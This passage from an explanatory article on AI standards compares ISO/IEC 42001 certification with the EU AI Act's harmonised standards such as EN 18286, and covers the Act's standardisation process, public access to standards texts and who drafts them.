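Bologa also says that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Google Cloud says of its own certificate that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". This is the central weakness for frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no capability threshold at which a developer must do more, requires no particular test for dangerous capabilities, and does not forbid any release. Given the same evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons,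 one developer might treat the risk as unacceptable and hold the model back, while another might accept it under looser criteria and release the model. Both could keep their certificates if each followed its own procedure and broke no law.

The audit also concerns the process, so a company can change its models between audits. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft expanded the range of models behind Copilot between the product's first and second certifications. A management system should work this way, since a new audit for every model would be impractical, but it means the certificate is not evidence about any particular model. Certifiers tend to be careful about what a certificate shows. EY CertifyPoint, for example, stated on a certificate for Google under the quality management standard ISO 9001 that a sample-based assessment gives no assurance about the organisation's performance.

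Agents, which take actions with little human involvement, make the problem harder. Nannini and colleagues, who include the standards expert Adam Leon Smith and James Gealy of the nonprofit SaferAI, argue that the rules for an agent depend on its field, its actions and the people it affects. They advise providers to start by listing everything the agent does and connects to. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the European technical standards now in development will probably not fully address the risks of agents. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves more of the detail to each organisation.

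Developers' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, deal more directly with frontier risks. They typically describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Their weakness is that the developer writes them and can change them. In principle, a developer could adopt its framework's thresholds as its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, and auditors would then have to check whether it kept to them. Anthropic says only that its certification "builds on" work that includes the policy, so it is unclear whether the auditors looked at the thresholds at all. If developers published their risk criteria and statements of applicability, outsiders could answer that question and would learn more than they do from the certificate.

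A certificate for an AI system itself would be different from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment have started work on a high-level framework for schemes that would certify AI systems. ISO/IEC 42006 already allows such a scheme to count an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence, to avoid testing the same thing twice. The rest of the evidence would have to come from tests of the system. In its September 2025 plans, SC 42 expected the standard on testing machine learning systems within three years, and the one for systems that keep learning in use in five years or more.

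## Why the EU AI Act relies on separate European standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, even though governments usually have good reason to base their laws on international standards. If every country wrote its own technical rules, manufacturers would have to redesign and retest their products for each market. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade therefore requires members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

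Members of the World Trade Organization may depart from an international standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way of reaching a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. In 2002, Peru won a case against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species although an international food standard allowed it for others. Peru had to show that the international standard would have served the EU's aims, and a country objecting to the EU's choice of AI standards would have to show the same for ISO/IEC 42001. It might also have to argue that the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies, since the agreement covers goods and many AI systems are online services.

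### How a standard gains legal effect

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example in hiring or law enforcement. It leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, as EU product law has done since 1985. Article 40 gives these standards their legal effect. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes a process with five steps:

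1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, for standards on particular legal requirements. Its AI request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the texts. Experts join through their national standards bodies, as they do in JTC 1.
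3. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act.
4. **Citation.** If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. **Presumption.** From then on, authorities must presume that a system or provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

The presumption is weaker than an approval because authorities can still show that a system breaks the law, although the burden of proof is on them. The presumption covers only what is listed in an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's articles. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, can also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

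JTC 1 has no equivalent of the European Commission's assessment of draft standards. The Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven officials observe JTC 21 but don't vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Under the checklist for the final review, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. Requirements should also concern the product, not the company or its resources. Most of these criteria would be hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to meet.

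### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

European committees often start from an international text. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between the IEC and CENELEC, allow each pair of organizations to develop a document jointly and vote on it in parallel. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt an existing international standard, which then carries the prefix "EN ISO/IEC". Their national members, in 34 countries, must publish every European Standard as a national standard without altering it. When these members vote, larger countries' votes carry more weight, unlike in ISO.

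Adoption under these agreements has no legal effect under the AI Act. A text can be a European Standard for years without the Commission citing it.

### Two management standards compared

CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, but the Commission does not appear to have cited it. JTC 21 wrote a different standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

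| | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | EN 18286:2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | SC 42, for worldwide use | JTC 21, at the Commission's request |
| Meant for | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Main purpose | Managing AI in line with the organisation's policy and objectives | Meeting Article 17 of the AI Act |
| Risks of most concern | Those that affect the organisation's AI objectives | Those to health, safety and fundamental rights |
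| Cited under the AI Act | Apparently not | Yes, on 14 October 2026 |
| Presumption of conformity | None | Yes, for the requirements it covers |

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In 2024, the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, similarly found ISO and IEC work on AI risk too centred on organisations' goals to protect individuals in the way the Act intends.

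If the model that ranks job applicants in the previous section marks down women, an employer focused on its own objectives may see only a small risk, because rejected applicants seldom sue. Under the Act's definition, the harm to applicants counts even if the employer loses nothing. The contrast is not absolute, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an impact assessment, but a legislator trying to protect applicants has good reason not to let the organisation decide how much harm is acceptable.

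The Article 17 duty also falls on a different company. The supplier of the ranking model needs the quality management system, but the employer in the example does not need one because it only uses the model.

### What EN 18286 covers and leaves out

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for all sectors, with requirements and guidance on governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life. Article 17 lists what the provider's quality management system must contain, including procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring after the product is on the market, and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, helped draft the standard. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it welcomes the fact that legal requirements have been turned into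 verifiable processes.

These are still processes, whereas the Commission prefers requirements on the product. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises work on data quality or human oversight, but the detailed requirements for the system itself belong in the other standards. A provider could follow EN 18286 in full and still have no presumption that its system is accurate enough or keeps adequate logs. CEN-CENELEC's statement that the standard "changes everything" is therefore premature.

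The standard also has little direct bearing on frontier models, because the current request concerns high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity.

### The case against separate standards, and the example of logging

One objection to separate European standards is that they duplicate international ones. A supplier that sells worldwide may now want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its customers and EN 18286 for European regulators, although the two overlap a good deal. Large companies can combine them in one system, but small ones will find that harder. If other governments also write their own versions, the market will split, which the trade rules are meant to prevent. Writing separate standards also takes up experts' time, which is already scarce in SC 42, and many of the same people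 work on both the European and international standards.

An international committee has no duty to write a text that satisfies European law, and non-EU countries can outvote EU countries. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that the Commission should be able to insist on drafting within the European system. The Commission's position is less sweeping. It prefers international standards and asks for new ones where the existing texts don't match the Act.

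Logging shows how international and European standards can fit together. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what went wrong. SC 42's ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in AI systems generally, while JTC 21's draft EN 18229-1 covers it for the Act. Much of the engineering is the same everywhere, but laws differ in what they require systems to record. For remote biometric identification, for instance, the Act requires logs to include the start and end time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. A European standard could avoid most of the duplication by referring to the ISO/IEC text for the common method and adding the records the Act requires. This would not have been enough for quality management, where the Commission's disagreement was about the purpose of the quality management system.

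The strongest practical argument against the European route is the delay. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Several will probably miss that date. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry only in May 2026. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), were still drafts in Slovenian editions dated July. EN 18286 appears to be the only standard cited under the Act so far.

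The delay has already affected the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The resulting amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption. If the other standards take as long, JTC 21 must finish them by about the end of August 2027 for them to be cited by 2 December, and providers would still have no time to apply them before the first duties begin.

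### Who can read the standards

Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling their documents. ISO charges around 200 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001, and even the draft standards for the AI Act are on sale. Microsoft can easily afford this, but a charity checking a system against all ten areas of the Commission's request would have to buy a whole set of documents.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for free access to four of them. The Commission refused, but in March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal because of an overriding public interest in disclosure. CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024) points out that the Court did not abolish the standards bodies' copyright, so people may read the texts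 but are not necessarily free to republish them. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that the applicants' lawyers expected a much larger effect, "a full reset" of the system, because few people would buy standards that the Commission had to give away.

In September 2024 the Commission also decided to release ISO and IEC standards on request. ISO and the IEC sued in December, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) summarises their arguments. They say that the March ruling covered only European harmonised standards, that the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation, and that the Commission was wrong to offer the texts to anyone in the world. They also invoke the trade agreement, arguing that nobody expects them to perform their tasks under it for free. The case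 still appears to be pending.

A judgment of 21 April 2026 has probably weakened the first argument. It concerned ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, which an EU directive makes compulsory. The Court held that interested parties must have free and effective access to those methods (Baldari, 2026). Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, adds that the EU would be responsible for the costs, which may limit ISO's losses. CEN and CENELEC welcomed the judgment, again because it left copyright untouched (*CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach*, 2026).

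Among AI standards, the public has the strongest claim to free access to EN 18286, now that the Commission has cited it. The 2024 and 2026 judgments do not establish the same right for ISO/IEC 42001, because the AI Act does not rely on it. However, the argument for free access would extend to ISO/IEC 24970 if a cited European standard required readers to follow it.

### Who writes them

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. It complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public.

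The Commission replied that it had no official figures but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. Both majorities could be right only if the two counts covered different people or classified them differently. For example, a self-employed consultant might count as "independent" in one and as business in the other. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

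Even a headcount would not show who has influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every group. The EU gives these two organisations and their trade union and environmental counterparts a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, including AI. They still report that the length and cost of the process limit what they can do. Handing delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts may have made this worse, since those with the time and money to be active already had an advantage.

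The Commission defended industry's role by saying that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to those rules, but it doesn't justify keeping employers' names secret. CEN and CENELEC answered that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI work, including through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

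The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in April 2026 that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public may see minutes or lists of participants. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) summarises her decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged it to use its existing powers to make the standards bodies more open. The Commission can therefore keep its current procedures.

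These findings concern JTC 21. The Ombudsman has no authority over ISO or the IEC, and Corporate Europe Observatory's percentage does not apply to SC 42. Some of the underlying problems also affect JTC 1, since participation takes time and money, and ISO and the IEC sell their standards. JTC 1 is less accountable in one respect, because no public authority has to approve its standards before publication. But its standards also have less legal force until a government decides to use them.

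### Colorado's different use of ISO/IEC 42001

Colorado's 2024 AI law named ISO/IEC 42001. It required companies using high-risk AI to have a reasonable risk management programme, and listed the standard and NIST's risk management framework as guides to what was reasonable. A company that discovered and corrected its own violation could also defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed these documents or an equivalent framework. The legislature postponed the law in 2025 and went on revising it, so the 2024 text is not a guide to companies' current duties. The standard suited Colorado's purpose better than it would have suited Article 17, because Colorado wanted evidence that an organisation had taken reasonable care, and a management system standard can provide some.
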